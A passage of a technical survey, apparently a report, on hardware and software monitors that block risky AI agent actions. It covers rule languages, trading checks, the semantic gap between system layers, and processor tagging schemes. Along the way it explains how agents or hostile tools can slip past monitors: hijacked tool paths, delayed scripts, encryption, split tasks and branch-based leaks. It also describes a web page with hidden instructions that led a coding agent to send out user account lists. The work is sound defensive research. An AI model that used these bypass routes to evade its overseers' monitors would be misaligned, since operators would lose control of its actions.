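Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on several kinds of agent. The rules caught over 90% of risky programs written by a coding agent. They also prevented an agent controlling a robot arm from carrying out any hazardous task in ten categories, while the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Because the rules were based on descriptions of the risks in the tests, these results show that the rule language can express useful rules, but not that the rules would catch risks nobody had described.

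In this language, the hardest part of a rule is its conditions, which are ordinary program code. It is easy to build hardware that compares an amount with 1,000, or that stops a robot from pouring water on a laptop by checking a list of permitted objects. Checking whether a program is destructive is much harder, because a program can delete a file in many ways. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky programs, but some covered only the sensitive files in the examples it had seen, and another banned pouring altogether, even onto a houseplant.

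*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on rules about the order of actions. Its system, Agent-C, can require a shop's agent to identify a customer before looking up an order, and can also require that the order belongs to that customer. To check the second condition, Agent-C has to query the shop's database, because the agent's past actions may not show who owns the order. A monitor on a separate chip would need a trustworthy way to make that query.

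On customer-service tests, Agent-C raised compliance with the shop's and airline's policies from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The 100% largely follows from the design, since Agent-C runs no call that breaks the rules it has encoded. The share of tasks completed within policy is more informative. It also rose, by about four percentage points for each model, which shows that a blocked agent can still finish its work if it gets another try.

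Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, give a more general form, which they call policies on paths. Each policy is a function

π(A, P, s, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

where A is the agent, P the steps it has taken so far, s the action it proposes and Σ a record shared by all the organisation's agents. The result is the estimated probability that the action would violate the policy. Ordinary access control uses only the agent's identity and the type of action. The message rule also needs P, and a rule that one agent may not combine data from two separated departments may need Σ.

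The monitor can keep a few values for each task, such as the most sensitive data read so far, whether a human has given approval and the number of steps taken. It updates them after each action, so, like the two-state machine, it doesn't have to reread the whole path each time.

Kaptein and colleagues combine n policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, the score is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the monitor may block an action even though every policy gave it a low score. The formula treats the policies as independent, which is doubtful if several of them depend on the same fact. Policies that return only 0 or 1 avoid the problem, because the monitor blocks the action if any of them returns 1. The paper reports no experiments, and Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company developing such a system.

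One of the paper's sample policies blocks an outside action by a high-risk agent unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Under this wording, one approval would allow every later outside action. An approval for a $1,500 transfer, for example, should name the payee and amount, and the monitor should delete the approval after use.

A monitor that enforces approval rules also has to receive the approvals. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules, each requiring approval or confirmation before one type of risky action. The rules flagged 70% of successful attacks, but also 29% of harmless runs overall and 79% of harmless runs in banking tasks. The recordings contained no approvals, so the monitor treated every transfer as unapproved.

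Rules that checked where a payee's details came from did better, but an attacker could defeat a simple version of the check by planting one line of text that made the payee look legitimate. This worked in 94 to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying the payee to the lookup that actually produced it fixed this weakness. A hardware monitor should similarly accept approvals only through a channel that the agent can't write to.

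### When the rule is a trained classifier

A firm could also train a classifier to estimate how deceptive a message is and block every message that scores above 0.9. This rule is a safety property because a violation is visible at the step where the score passes 0.9. But the monitor is then enforcing "send no message that scores above 0.9", which differs from "do not deceive the user" wherever the classifier is wrong.

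Even simple explicit rules can work much better than a classifier. Kamath and colleagues tested DynaGuard, a language model that judges an agent's output against written policies, alongside AgentSpec and Agent-C, which enforce explicit rules. Agents running on open-weight models complied with the policies 38% of the time without any guard, 74% with DynaGuard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. In one test, DynaGuard let an agent reveal an order's details before it had identified the customer. A rule that stored one bit, recording whether the customer had been identified, would have prevented this. These tests favour explicit rules because the policies could be written down exactly. A classifier may still be useful against deception, where it may be the only option.

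A classifier is also harder to verify. An engineer can check the two-state machine completely by trying each type of event in each state. Nobody can check a model with a billion parameters this way, so it fails Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse and test completely. Testers can estimate its error rate on samples, but an attacker will look for inputs unlike the samples. Retraining may change decisions that nobody meant to change.

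Kaptein and colleagues require a policy to give the same answer for the same inputs, so that an auditor can reproduce each decision. A classifier can meet this requirement if the firm fixes its parameters and arithmetic, but a language model that picks its words partly at random can't.

It is safer to let the classifier add restrictions but never remove them. For example, a high score could set a bit in the state machine that holds outside messages until a person reviews them, while the 1,000-dollar limit applies whatever the score. An attacker who fools the classifier then gets past the extra check but not the limit.

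### Pre-trade checks on stock orders

Stock markets already have blocking monitors for fast automated actions. In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before they reach the market. Some brokers had let customers send orders under the broker's name without these checks. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* calculates that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars, can place 120,000 orders worth 720 million dollars in the two minutes before anyone notices.

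The rule's requirements, which the SEC also summarises in guidance for brokers, include controls that:

- block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit;
- block orders whose price or size is out of range, singly or over a short period;
- block orders that appear to be duplicates;
- block orders for securities that the broker or customer may not trade;
- let only authorised people use the trading system.

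The broker generally must control these checks itself and review them at least once a year. It must also send reports of completed trades to its surveillance staff immediately, so the rule combines blocking with logging.

All the checks on orders are safety properties. Most compare a number with a limit or look up a name in a list, and the rest need a running total or a short record of recent orders. Trading firms that compete on speed often run the checks in field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the firm can configure after manufacture.

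By a rough calculation, a circuit can receive and check a trading order in less than a microsecond. A 150-byte order takes 120 nanoseconds to arrive over a ten-gigabit link, and 30 cycles of checking at 300 megahertz would add about 100 nanoseconds. The network connections add some further delay. Wang and colleagues measured averages of 1.1 and 2.8 milliseconds to evaluate AgentSpec's conditions in software, more than 10,000 times as long as the 30 cycles. That delay is fine for an agent that takes seconds to act, but too long for a trading firm that competes over microseconds.

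The rule did not prevent a disaster at Knight Capital, a large US broker, on 1 August 2012. Knight's order router was supposed to split customers' orders into smaller ones and stop when it had filled them. According to the SEC, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. This left Knight with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold short. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

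Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of the router's servers. The old code had once included a check that stopped the router when an order was complete, but Knight had moved that check and never retested the code. MLex's *SEC fines Knight Capital $12 mln for 2012 trading violations* (2013) adds that the firm had ignored error messages. Knight had nothing in place to stop the orders while staff worked out what those messages meant.

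A simple separate monitor would have prevented most of the loss. It could have counted the shares sent for each customer order and blocked any beyond the number ordered. Even a cap on the firm's total unwanted position would have helped. If the positions grew steadily, a $100 million cap would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. If losses grew in proportion, Knight would have lost about $7 million instead of $460 million.

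Knight paid 12 million dollars to settle the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. But requiring limits by law doesn't guarantee that firms set good ones. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, still lists firms' failure to set reasonable order limits and capital thresholds among its findings.

Stock orders suit hardware checks better than most agent actions do. An order has a fixed format, so a circuit can be built to find the price and quantity, while an agent can make the same request through a tool call, a shell command or a script. The broker can check orders at a gateway where those fields are readable, but an agent's request is often encrypted by the time it reaches the network card. Limits on the fields also catch much of what the broker wants to stop, because an order for a million shares is dangerous whatever the reason for it, whereas the danger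 of an email depends on its meaning. A trading program can usually correct and resend a blocked order, while an agent may try to get the same result another way.

A designer can make some agent actions more like orders. The firm could require every payment to go through a gateway that accepts only messages in a fixed format, with the payee, amount and approval number. The gateway would be the only part of the machine with the key that the bank requires. A small circuit could then apply the 1,000-dollar rule to each message. This would not work for the agent's emails or code, which need free text to be useful.

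## What a monitor can see at each level of the machine

A monitor can apply the 1,000-dollar rule only where it can read the amount. The 900-dollar transfer changes form several times between the model and the bank, and most of those forms hide the amount, the payee or both. The transfer is easiest to read near the model, but that is also where an agent has the most ways around a monitor.

### The transfer at seven levels

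The table shows what a monitor could read at each level if nobody had set up the machine to help it.

| Level | Amount | Payee | Agent's identity | User's instruction | Events per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model tokens | Yes | Yes | Usually only the customer's account | Yes | About 500 per conversation |
| Parsed tool call | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the harness attaches it | About 5 per agent |
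| CPU instructions | A number without a label | Pieces without a label | No | No | Billions per core |
| System calls | No, if encrypted | Only the bank's network address | The process | No | Thousands or more |
| Memory writes | Somewhere, without a label | Somewhere, without a label | No | Somewhere, without a label | Over 100 million |
| Encrypted packets | No | Only the bank's network address | Only the machine | No | Up to 800,000 |
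| Request after the bank decrypts it | Yes | Yes | Usually only the firm's account | No | Under one |

The event rates are approximate. Errico estimates that agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute, or about five a second, which leaves a monitor 200 milliseconds to check each one. The memory figure assumes a busy server writes ten gigabytes a second in blocks of 64 bytes. That is about 156 million writes a second, or one every six nanoseconds. A monitor can compare an address with a limit in that time, but it cannot work out what the data means. The packet rate assumes a full ten-gigabit link.

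The parsed tool call is the most informative level. Errico defines an action as a tool, an operation, its parameters, the identities behind it, the context and the time. The context includes the user's original request and the sensitivity of the data the agent has read so far. In Errico's example, an agent emails customer data to an outside partner. The email alone could be legitimate, but the user had asked for a sales summary for the company's own leadership.

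The model's tokens contain most of the same facts, since the user's instruction is in the prompt. But a monitor on the accelerator would read a request that the harness may still change or reject, and it couldn't follow what a script does while running on the CPU.

Inside the CPU, an amount of money is a number in a register, a small store for the values the processor is working on. Unless the processor attaches tags to its data, nothing marks the number as money, and the same register may hold something else a moment later.

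System calls give a clearer view of local actions. A request to delete a file names the file, and the kernel has a record of which process made the request. For the transfer, however, the kernel receives only the bank's network address and bytes that the payment tool already encrypted.

The amount becomes readable again when the bank decrypts the request. By then the transfer has passed the firm's commit point, although the bank could still refuse it.

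### Why meaning is lost on the way down

Researchers in virtual machine security call this loss of meaning the semantic gap. A virtual machine's operating system works with files and processes, but the hypervisor, the software layer beneath it, has direct access only to memory, registers and device operations. *SoK*, a survey by Jain, Baig and colleagues of tools for inspecting virtual machines, illustrates the gap with the task of listing the running programs.

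The hypervisor has to find the kernel's list of process records in memory, work out where each field starts and follow the pointers from one record to the next. A Linux process record had more than 50 fields at the time, and new kernel versions, which came out every two to three months, could rearrange those fields. An attacker who controls the kernel can also remove a process's record from the list while the process continues to run.

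With an agent, there is also a gap between what a process does and what the user wanted. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLoupe* that scheduling an automatic job on a computer can be harmless or malicious, depending on the request behind it. Similarly, a correct payment and a fraudulent one may differ only in the account number.

Software can partly reconnect actions with their reasons. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) copied an agent's conversation with its model before encryption and recorded the system calls of the agent and every program it started. It then matched the two records by process, time and shared names. In one test, a web page with hidden instructions led a coding agent to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. Matching reduced 521 events to 37, from which a second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task.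 One attack is little evidence of accuracy. The analysis also ran alongside the agent without holding it up, so the system improves logging but does not block actions.

### Why control is lost on the way up

An agent or a hostile tool may bypass a monitor that checks tool calls, or change the programs that the monitor depends on. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how an add-on can change the setting for where the machine looks for programs, so that a trusted tool's name starts a different program. The monitor would approve a call to a payment tool, but the attacker's version would run.

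Mistakes in the harness can have the same effect. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) warns that vetting add-ons does not help if the harness runs their setup code before it checks permissions, and that a sandbox does not help if the harness picks a tool's program from outside the sandbox.

Lower layers are harder to get around and can be much smaller. Jain and colleagues compared the Linux kernel, which had 12 million lines of code, to Xen, a hypervisor with half a million. Between 2006 and early 2014, public records listed 903 vulnerabilities in Linux and 24 in Xen. That is about 75 per million lines for Linux and 48 for Xen, so most of the difference in totals came from size.

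*AgentKernel* (2026) combines two levels. Before a tool runs, a check on the tool call uses the agent's identity and the source of its inputs to list the system calls that the tool may make. The kernel then enforces the list on the tool and every process it starts. For the transfer, the list might allow only one connection to the bank. A hostile payment tool could not contact another server, but it could still request a transfer of 9,000 dollars instead of 900, because both requests use the same system calls.

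*Governed MCP* (2026) instead moves the check on tool calls into the kernel. The agent's code runs in a confined environment without access to the kernel's memory, so it can't alter or skip the check. The meaning of each call is still available to the check, but only if the agent has no other way to run programs. One of the check's six layers uses a model, which is far harder to verify than a list of rules.

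### Encryption, scripts, split tasks and remote effects

Encryption hides the transfer from every level below the program that encrypts it. Zheng et al. and Bao et al. attach probes to common encryption libraries to copy the text just before the program encrypts it. These probes would miss a transfer from a script that uses its own encryption code. A blocking monitor therefore needs a stronger method, such as decrypting the traffic on a DPU or having the bank require a hardware signature.

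Code the agent writes can hide the amount or the payee even without encryption. A script may multiply 300 by three, or fetch the payee's details from a web page after the monitor has read the script. A script can also run much later. In a test by Bao and colleagues, an agent wrote a hostile script and scheduled it. The machine's scheduler, which was not part of the agent, later started the script, and the script opened a connection of the kind attackers use to control a machine. A monitor that followed only the agent's own processes would have missed the connection.

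Bao and colleagues traced the connection by labeling each file the agent wrote to identify the exchange with the model that had led to it. Any process that opened or ran the file received the same label. The system slowed three ordinary coding tasks by 4.5 to 8%. The researchers have not measured how often labels spread to unrelated processes or get lost. The designer of a blocking monitor would need to know both, because a label that spreads too far causes false blocks.

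Labels could also help when an agent splits a harmful task into harmless steps. It might copy a customer file, compress the copy, rename it and upload it as a backup. A monitor that searched outgoing data for customers' names would find none in the compressed file, but a label passed from each copy to the next would still be attached at the upload. Labels don't help if several agents divide a large payment into small ones. The monitor then has to keep a running total at a point that all the payments pass through, such as the bank account.

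Some effects take place entirely on another company's computers. If an agent tells a cloud service to delete a database, the firm's machine only sends a short message, which might differ by one word from a request to list the database. An agent could also set up a monthly payment that the bank would keep sending after the firm had switched the agent off. To catch such requests, the firm's monitor has to interpret each service's format. The alternative is to limit what the service lets the agent's account do.

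### Reading the host's memory from outside

A chip beside the processor can recover some of the lost meaning by reading the host's memory. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025) describes a current product in which such a chip, a DPU, inspects the host's memory and reports new processes, suspicious remote connections and fingerprints of running programs. These reports could expose a hostile script, but the details they give are much less specific than the payee of a transfer.

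#### Snapshots and bus watching

*Copilot* (Petroni, Fraser and colleagues, 2004) describes a monitor on an expansion card that read parts of the host's memory every 30 seconds. It computed fingerprints of the kernel's code and system call table, which should not change while the machine runs, and compared them with fingerprints from a clean state. The card detected 12 rootkits, programs that attackers use to hide in a system, each within 30 seconds of installation. Checking every 30 seconds reduced a web server's throughput by less than 1%, compared with 13.5% for continuous checking.

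A rootkit can avoid snapshots by altering the kernel briefly and then undoing the change. If a change lasts d seconds and the monitor takes a snapshot every T seconds, the chance of catching it is about d/T, as long as d is smaller than T. With a snapshot every 30 seconds, the monitor would have about a 1 in 600 chance of catching a change that lasts 50 milliseconds.

Vigilare, first published in 2012, monitors the memory bus, which carries the processor's writes to memory. *Hardware Techniques against Memory Corruption Attacks* (Moon, 2017) describes the design and its tests. A circuit compares the address of every write with the addresses of the kernel's fixed parts. Nothing should write there after startup, so the circuit can raise an alarm on any match without interpreting the data.

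In the experiments, an attack changed the system call table and restored it after a set time, between 10 milliseconds and one second. Vigilare caught all 500 changes with no noticeable slowdown. A monitor that took snapshots every 50 milliseconds caught every change that lasted longer than that, but slowed a memory benchmark by 17.5% on average. With snapshots every second, the slowdown fell to about 0.5%, but the monitor caught no more than 5% of the changes that lasted less than 50 milliseconds and about half of those that lasted 500 milliseconds. The formula d/T, the duration of a change divided by the time between snapshots, predicts much the same detection rates.

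These tests ran on a 50-megahertz processor, with about a megabyte of kernel memory to protect. A version for a 666-megahertz ARM processor also worked. In current server CPUs, the memory controller is on the same chip as the cores, so the manufacturer would probably have to build the circuit into the chip.

#### Why they detect and do not block

Neither Copilot nor the original Vigilare circuit could have stopped the 900-dollar transaction. Copilot reads memory after the host has written to it, and it can't pause the CPU or read its registers. Vigilare's original circuit receives a copy of each write while the write itself continues to memory. Jain and colleagues considered preventing attacks by checking every write instead of searching memory periodically, but judged the overhead prohibitive. Even if every write were checked, some changes take several writes, so a check partway through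 could mistake an ordinary update for an attack.

A later version of Vigilare does block writes. Its circuit sits between the bus and the memory and holds each write for one clock cycle while it checks the address. The memory already took 12 cycles to respond, and Moon found no visible slowdown. But the circuit enforces only a ban on writing to certain addresses. This works for the kernel's code, which stays in one place, but the payment tool may write the amount to a different address each time, and writing the number 900 to memory is not in itself a violation. The data may also stay in the processor's cache for a while, and on many servers the network card can read it from there before it crosses the memory bus.

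The host can also mislead a monitor that reads its memory. The monitor needs certain tables to find a program's data, but their location is stored in a CPU register that an outside device can't read. The host can also use the IOMMU to block the device's access to parts of memory. Jain and colleagues concluded that all the tools they surveyed for bridging the semantic gap trusted the operating system they were inspecting, although people often built these tools because they didn't trust that system.

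Chevalier, Plaquin and colleagues (2018) narrowed the gap by modifying the code on the main CPU to report its behaviour to a separate processor. A payment tool could report the payee and amount in the same way. A script that the agent wrote would not send this report, so the network card would have to refuse any connection to the bank without one.

### Which level suits which rule

A low-level monitor can enforce a rule about files, network addresses or fixed areas of memory because it can read everything the rule refers to. A rule about payments or the meaning of a message needs a higher-level monitor to make the decision and a lower-level one to block actions that bypass it.

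| Rule | Where to make the decision | How to close the other routes |
|---|---|---|
| No transfer above 1,000 dollars without approval | Parsed tool call or payment gateway | The network card refuses connections to the bank from anything else |
| No outside message after reading a customer file | System calls, which show the read | The network card holds the agent's outside traffic |
| No deletion of protected files | System calls | A layer below the kernel keeps the old version |
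| No contact with unapproved sites | Packets | All traffic leaves through the same card |
| No changes to the kernel's code | Memory writes | The processor discards altered copies in its caches |
| No more than 50 actions without a report | Parsed tool calls | The kernel stops the agent's processes at the limit |
| No deceptive messages | The finished text, with a classifier | The network card accepts messages only from the program that runs the classifier |

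Closing the other routes is easiest when a rule concerns few destinations. The small firm has one bank, so the network card needs only a short list of addresses. But a message to someone outside the firm can leave by many routes, so the card would have to stop almost all outside traffic from an agent that has read a customer file.

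## A monitor inside the processor core

Blocking almost all outside traffic after an agent has read a customer file would stop many harmless messages. A monitor inside the processor core could be more selective. The core executes every instruction that a program on the CPU uses to copy or calculate data, so the monitor could mark the customer's data and follow it. It could also stop an instruction before its result takes effect, because modern cores already run instructions provisionally and discard some of the results.

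### How a core makes results permanent

A program is a sequence of simple instructions, such as "load this number from memory" or "add these two numbers". A load from main memory can take 100 cycles or more, so a core that finished each instruction before starting the next would often be idle. Modern cores instead start an instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, even if earlier ones are unfinished. They also predict which way the program will branch and start executing instructions on that path before the prediction has been checked.

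Suppose the firm's payment tool asks for approval if the amount is above 1,000 dollars. The core may predict that the amount is below the limit and start preparing the payment before it has finished comparing the two. If the prediction is wrong, the core has to undo that work.

A processor core holds provisional results in a reorder buffer, which lists instructions in program order. An instruction leaves the buffer, or retires, only after it has finished and all earlier instructions have retired. The core then updates the program's permanent registers or releases the write to memory. Until an instruction retires, the core can cancel it and everything after it. Cores do this many times a second after wrong predictions, and also when an instruction causes an error, such as a division by zero. A monitor at retirement could use the same mechanism to cancel an instruction that breaks a rule.

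A cancelled load may still leave data in the cache, where a program can detect it by timing later loads. The Spectre attacks, published in 2018, exploited this. A check at retirement therefore stops forbidden writes, but not every leak between programs on the same machine.

Retirement also comes well before the commit point for most actions. The core retires many thousands of instructions while the payment tool builds and encrypts the request for 900 dollars, and none of them has an outside effect. The network card's driver then writes to a register on the card to signal that data is ready. After that, the card reads the request from memory by itself, and the core can no longer stop it. A monitor in the core has to block the write to the register, or an earlier write that put the request in the card's buffer.

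### A simple checker before retirement

*DIVA* (Austin, 1999) proposed a checker that verifies every instruction before it retires. The checker was meant to improve reliability, because processors had become too complex to test fully. Intel had recently offered to replace Pentium chips that made rare division errors, at an estimated cost of $475 million.

In DIVA, the main core sends each finished instruction to the checker in program order, along with its inputs and result. The checker repeats the calculation. At the same time, it rereads the inputs from the permanent registers and memory to confirm that the core used the right ones. If everything matches, the instruction retires. Otherwise, the checker puts in the correct value, cancels the later instructions and restarts the core.

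The checker can be much simpler than the core and still keep up with it. If one addition needs the result of another, the core has to do them in order, but the checker already has the core's results for both and can check them at the same time. Austin expected that engineers could formally verify such a small design, although verifying a whole modern core this way was impractical. This would meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough to analyse completely.

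Austin simulated a core that could start four instructions per cycle and had a 256-entry reorder buffer. The checker slowed nine benchmark programs by 3% on average and 14% at worst, mostly because it competed with the core for access to the data cache. An extra connection to the cache reduced the average slowdown to 0.1%. Austin argued that the checker would need little chip area and power but did not measure either.

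DIVA could not stop a fraudulent payment, because a core can execute every instruction of one correctly. But its design shows that a check can take longer without slowing programs much. Making the checker's pipeline four times as long slowed the programs by only another 0.8%, since the core could work on later instructions in the meantime.

The size of the buffer limits how long instructions can wait for a check. At two instructions per cycle, 256 entries hold 128 cycles of work, or 32 nanoseconds at four gigahertz. If every instruction had to wait longer than that, the buffer would fill and the core would slow down. A circuit can compare labels or look up a small table in 32 nanoseconds, but the software firewall Aegis typically takes about 260,000 times as long.

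### Tags and programmable rules

To enforce a rule about customer data, the checker must be able to distinguish that data from other numbers. Dhawan, Hriţcu and colleagues (2015), in *Architectural Support for Software-Defined Metadata Processing*, describe a processor that attaches a tag to every 64-bit word in its registers, caches and memory. They call the added hardware the Programmable Unit for Metadata Processing (PUMP). Each tag is also 64 bits long, enough to hold the address of a longer description, so a policy designer is not limited to a few labels.

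For every instruction, the PUMP looks up a rule of the form

opcode : (PC, CI, OP1, OP2, MR) → (PC′, R)

The opcode is the type of instruction, such as "add". The five inputs are tags. PC is the tag on the program counter, which marks the program's current position. CI is the tag on the instruction itself, OP1 and OP2 are the tags on the values it uses, and MR is the tag on the memory location it reads or writes. The rule either forbids the instruction or gives a new tag for the program counter (PC′) and one for the result (R).

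Software defines the rules, and the hardware caches recently used ones. If the rule is in the first-level cache, the check adds no delay. If no cache has it, the core pauses the program and runs protected software that determines whether the combination is permitted. If it is, the result goes into the cache; if not, the core raises an error. Writes to memory are checked before the stage that performs them, so a forbidden write never takes place. Ordinary programs can't change the tags or the rules.

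A rule receives only tags, so it can't compare a payment amount with 1,000 dollars. A trusted program would have to make the comparison and tag the payment as approved. But the tag on the program counter can record what a program has done, so it could hold the "clean" or "restricted" state that the rule about customer files needs.

Dhawan and colleagues simulated a simple one-gigahertz core on the SPEC CPU2006 benchmark programs. It enforced four policies together. They prevented programs from running data as code, misusing allocated memory and making jumps that the program's design did not allow, and they tracked where data came from. The first version was expensive, but the researchers reduced most of the costs considerably:

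| Increase over the same core without tags | First version | Optimised version |
|---|---|---|
| Running time, average | 50% | 8% |
| Running time, worst program | 780% | About 80% |
| Energy, average | About 220% | About 60% |
| Peak power | 76% | 10% |
| Area of on-chip memory | 190% | 110% |

Much of the saving was possible because neighbouring words usually have the same tag. In one program, a block of eight words contained only 1.14 different tags on average, so the memory could send each tag once per block. The processor also used 10-bit and 14-bit tags internally in place of the 64-bit ones. For most programs, adding another policy to the most demanding one increased running time by less than 1%. This suggests that a firm could enforce many rules with little more overhead than one.

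The increase in area is harder to accept. Tags made the ordinary caches only slightly larger, and most of the extra area held rules and tables for converting between long and short tags. The rules and tables might take up a smaller share of a server chip, which has much larger caches than the simulated processor. But a server core can retire several instructions per cycle, and each would need its own rule lookup. The simulated core handled one instruction at a time, so its 8% slowdown doesn't reliably predict the slowdown on a server.

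The engineering laboratory Draper (2016) traces the PUMP to a project that DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded between 2010 and 2015. It also describes a successor architecture called Dover. The company Dover Microsystems has turned this work into a product called CoreGuard. *The next cybersecurity battleground is inside the processor* (Turner, 2026) describes CoreGuard as a hardware layer that checks every instruction against programmable "micropolicies". In 2018, the chipmaker NXP engaged Dover Microsystems to work on embedded platforms, the small processors inside cars, appliances and industrial equipment.

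### CHERI capabilities

CHERI, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, uses tags only to protect pointers. An ordinary pointer holds a memory address, and a faulty or hostile program can change it to point somewhere else. CHERI replaces it with a capability, a 128-bit value that contains the address, the limits of the memory it may access and permissions such as "read only". A separate one-bit tag marks the capability as genuine.

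A program can narrow a capability's limits but not widen them. If the program overwrites part of a capability with ordinary data, the hardware clears the tag and the capability stops working. The core checks the tag, limits and permissions at each access, and raises an error if any check fails.

A firm could use this to confine a payment add-on that runs inside the agent software. The harness would give the add-on a capability for the payment request but none for the customer list in the same program's memory. A hostile add-on could not read the list directly, even by exploiting a memory error. But capabilities control access to memory and don't follow the data once it has been read. If the add-on is allowed to read a customer's details, it can copy them anywhere it may write. Dhawan and colleagues accordingly list CHERI among designs with a one-bit tag and a fixed check, while their own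 tags can carry any label.

The tags add one bit for every 128, which increases memory use by about 0.8%. Longer pointers can add more. A list entry with two pointers and an eight-byte number takes 24 bytes on an ordinary 64-bit processor but 40 with capabilities, or 48 after rounding up to keep the capabilities aligned. Programs with many such structures use more cache and memory bandwidth, but a program that mostly processes text or large arrays of numbers changes much less. Developers also have to recompile their software and sometimes rewrite code that treats pointers as plain numbers.

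Arm built Morello, a research processor with CHERI, which reached researchers in 2022. It can run a full operating system, so CHERI is not limited to tiny devices. Commercial work has concentrated on embedded processors, including designs from Codasip and SCI Semiconductor. The mainstream Intel, AMD and Arm processors that run most agents' tools do not have CHERI.

### Checking a log on a second core

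Some rules need more work per instruction than a small circuit can do. In *Flexible Hardware Acceleration for Instruction-Grain Program Monitoring*, Chen, Kozuch and colleagues (2008) let the monitored program run ahead while software on a second core checks what it has done. As each instruction retires, the first core writes a record of its type, inputs, outputs and memory addresses to a log in the shared cache. Each record compresses to less than a byte, so a 64-kilobyte log can hold records of over 65,000 instructions.

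This design checks instructions after they retire, so a bad instruction may already have changed the program's own memory. To confine the damage to that memory, the operating system pauses the program at each system call until the checker has processed the rest of the log. If the checker takes two nanoseconds per record, it clears a full log in about 130 microseconds, which is a negligible delay for a payment.

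System calls are a good place to wait because most actions with an outside effect need one, while ordinary calculations do not. But some high-speed programs control the network card directly, and others share memory with a kernel process that picks up their requests without a new system call. A firm would have to forbid these methods or make the program wait there too. The design also relies on the operating system to enforce the wait, so it would fail against an agent that had taken over the kernel.

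Chen and colleagues simulated two simple x86 cores running demanding benchmark programs. They tested five checkers, with hardware that skipped repeated checks and sped up the tracking of data. Four slowed the programs by 2% to 51% on average. The fifth, which looked for uses of unallocated or uninitialised memory, made them take 3.27 times as long. Software-only monitoring of this kind typically makes a program take 10 to 100 times as long.

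One of the five monitors marks data from the network as suspect and follows it through the program, which makes it the closest to a monitor for customer data. It slowed programs by 36%. Because it also occupies a second core, a job that takes one second unmonitored uses about 2.7 seconds of processor time across the two cores. The paper does not report the monitor's chip area or energy use, but the second core probably accounts for most of both. A firm could limit the overhead by monitoring only the tools that handle sensitive data.

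### A customer's balance on its way to the network

Suppose a firm's agent writes a script that reads a customer's balance from a file, converts it to cents and sends it in a report. On a processor with a PUMP, the firm could attach the tag CUSTOMER to the file's contents as they load into memory, and the tag NETWORK to the buffer for outgoing data. One rule gives the result of each instruction all the tags of its inputs, so the converted balance is still tagged CUSTOMER. Another rule forbids any write that would put a CUSTOMER value into a NETWORK location.

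| Step | Instruction | Tags on the inputs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load the balance into a register | CUSTOMER | Allow; the register gets CUSTOMER |
| 2 | Copy it to another register | CUSTOMER | Allow; the copy gets CUSTOMER |
| 3 | Multiply the copy by 100 | CUSTOMER, none | Allow; the product gets CUSTOMER |
| 4 | Store the product in a draft report | CUSTOMER | Allow; the draft gets CUSTOMER |
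| 5 | Write today's date to the network buffer | None | Allow; the location keeps NETWORK |
| 6 | Write the product to the network buffer | CUSTOMER | Block |

The monitor blocks step 6 even though the number in the report no longer matches the one in the file. It would also block the step if the script encrypted the report first, because encryption is arithmetic, so its output would also get the CUSTOMER tag. A monitor on the network card would find only unreadable bytes in that case. The script can still send the date, which the two-state rule would have blocked.

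The example is simpler than a real machine, where the kernel usually fills the network buffer on the script's behalf. Dhawan and colleagues applied their policies to individual programs and left protecting the operating system for later. A designer would therefore have to extend the tags to the kernel or check them when the script makes the system call.

The firm may also want to email customers their own balances, which this rule would prevent. The PUMP could make an exception for a small trusted program, identified by the tag on its instructions, that checks the recipient and removes the CUSTOMER tag. An agent would then try to get its messages through that program, so the check on the recipient has to be right.

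### Where tags spread too far or get lost

A script can pass on information without copying it. Suppose it sends "yes" if the balance is above 1,000 dollars and "no" otherwise. Both words are constants in the script and have no tag, so the monitor lets them through. With 32 such comparisons, the script could reveal a 32-bit balance exactly. This can also happen unintentionally, since ordinary code that converts text between formats may choose its output by branching on the input.

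The PUMP can cover this case by adding CUSTOMER to the program counter's tag whenever the program branches on a customer's data. Everything the program writes from then on also gets the tag. Unless the monitor can detect where the effect of the branch ends, it will block not only the balance but also an order for printer paper later in the same program.

Lookup tables raise the same difficulty. A program may use a customer's postcode to look up a delivery charge in a table. If the result takes only the table entry's tag, a program can remove the tag from customer data by looking up each character in a table that returns the same character. If the result also takes the postcode's tag, everything the program looks up by postcode counts as customer data, even a delivery charge printed on the firm's website.

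Chen and colleagues let their hardware lose some tags so that it would run faster. It keeps the tag when a program copies a value or adds a constant to it, but generally drops it when an instruction combines two values from different places, so the sum of two customers' balances would have no tag. This was reasonable because they wanted to catch attackers who overwrite memory. They examined security alerts from the first half of 2007 and found that every such flaw in open-source software involved direct copying. But an agent that summarises customer records will combine values all the time, so this hardware would often drop the tags on its data.

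Data also loses its tag when it leaves the processor for a disk, a network card or another computer, unless someone redesigns the connection to carry the tag. If the script saves the balance to an ordinary file, the operating system has to store the tag with the file and restore it when a second program reads the balance back.

### Why tags fail when the data passes through a model

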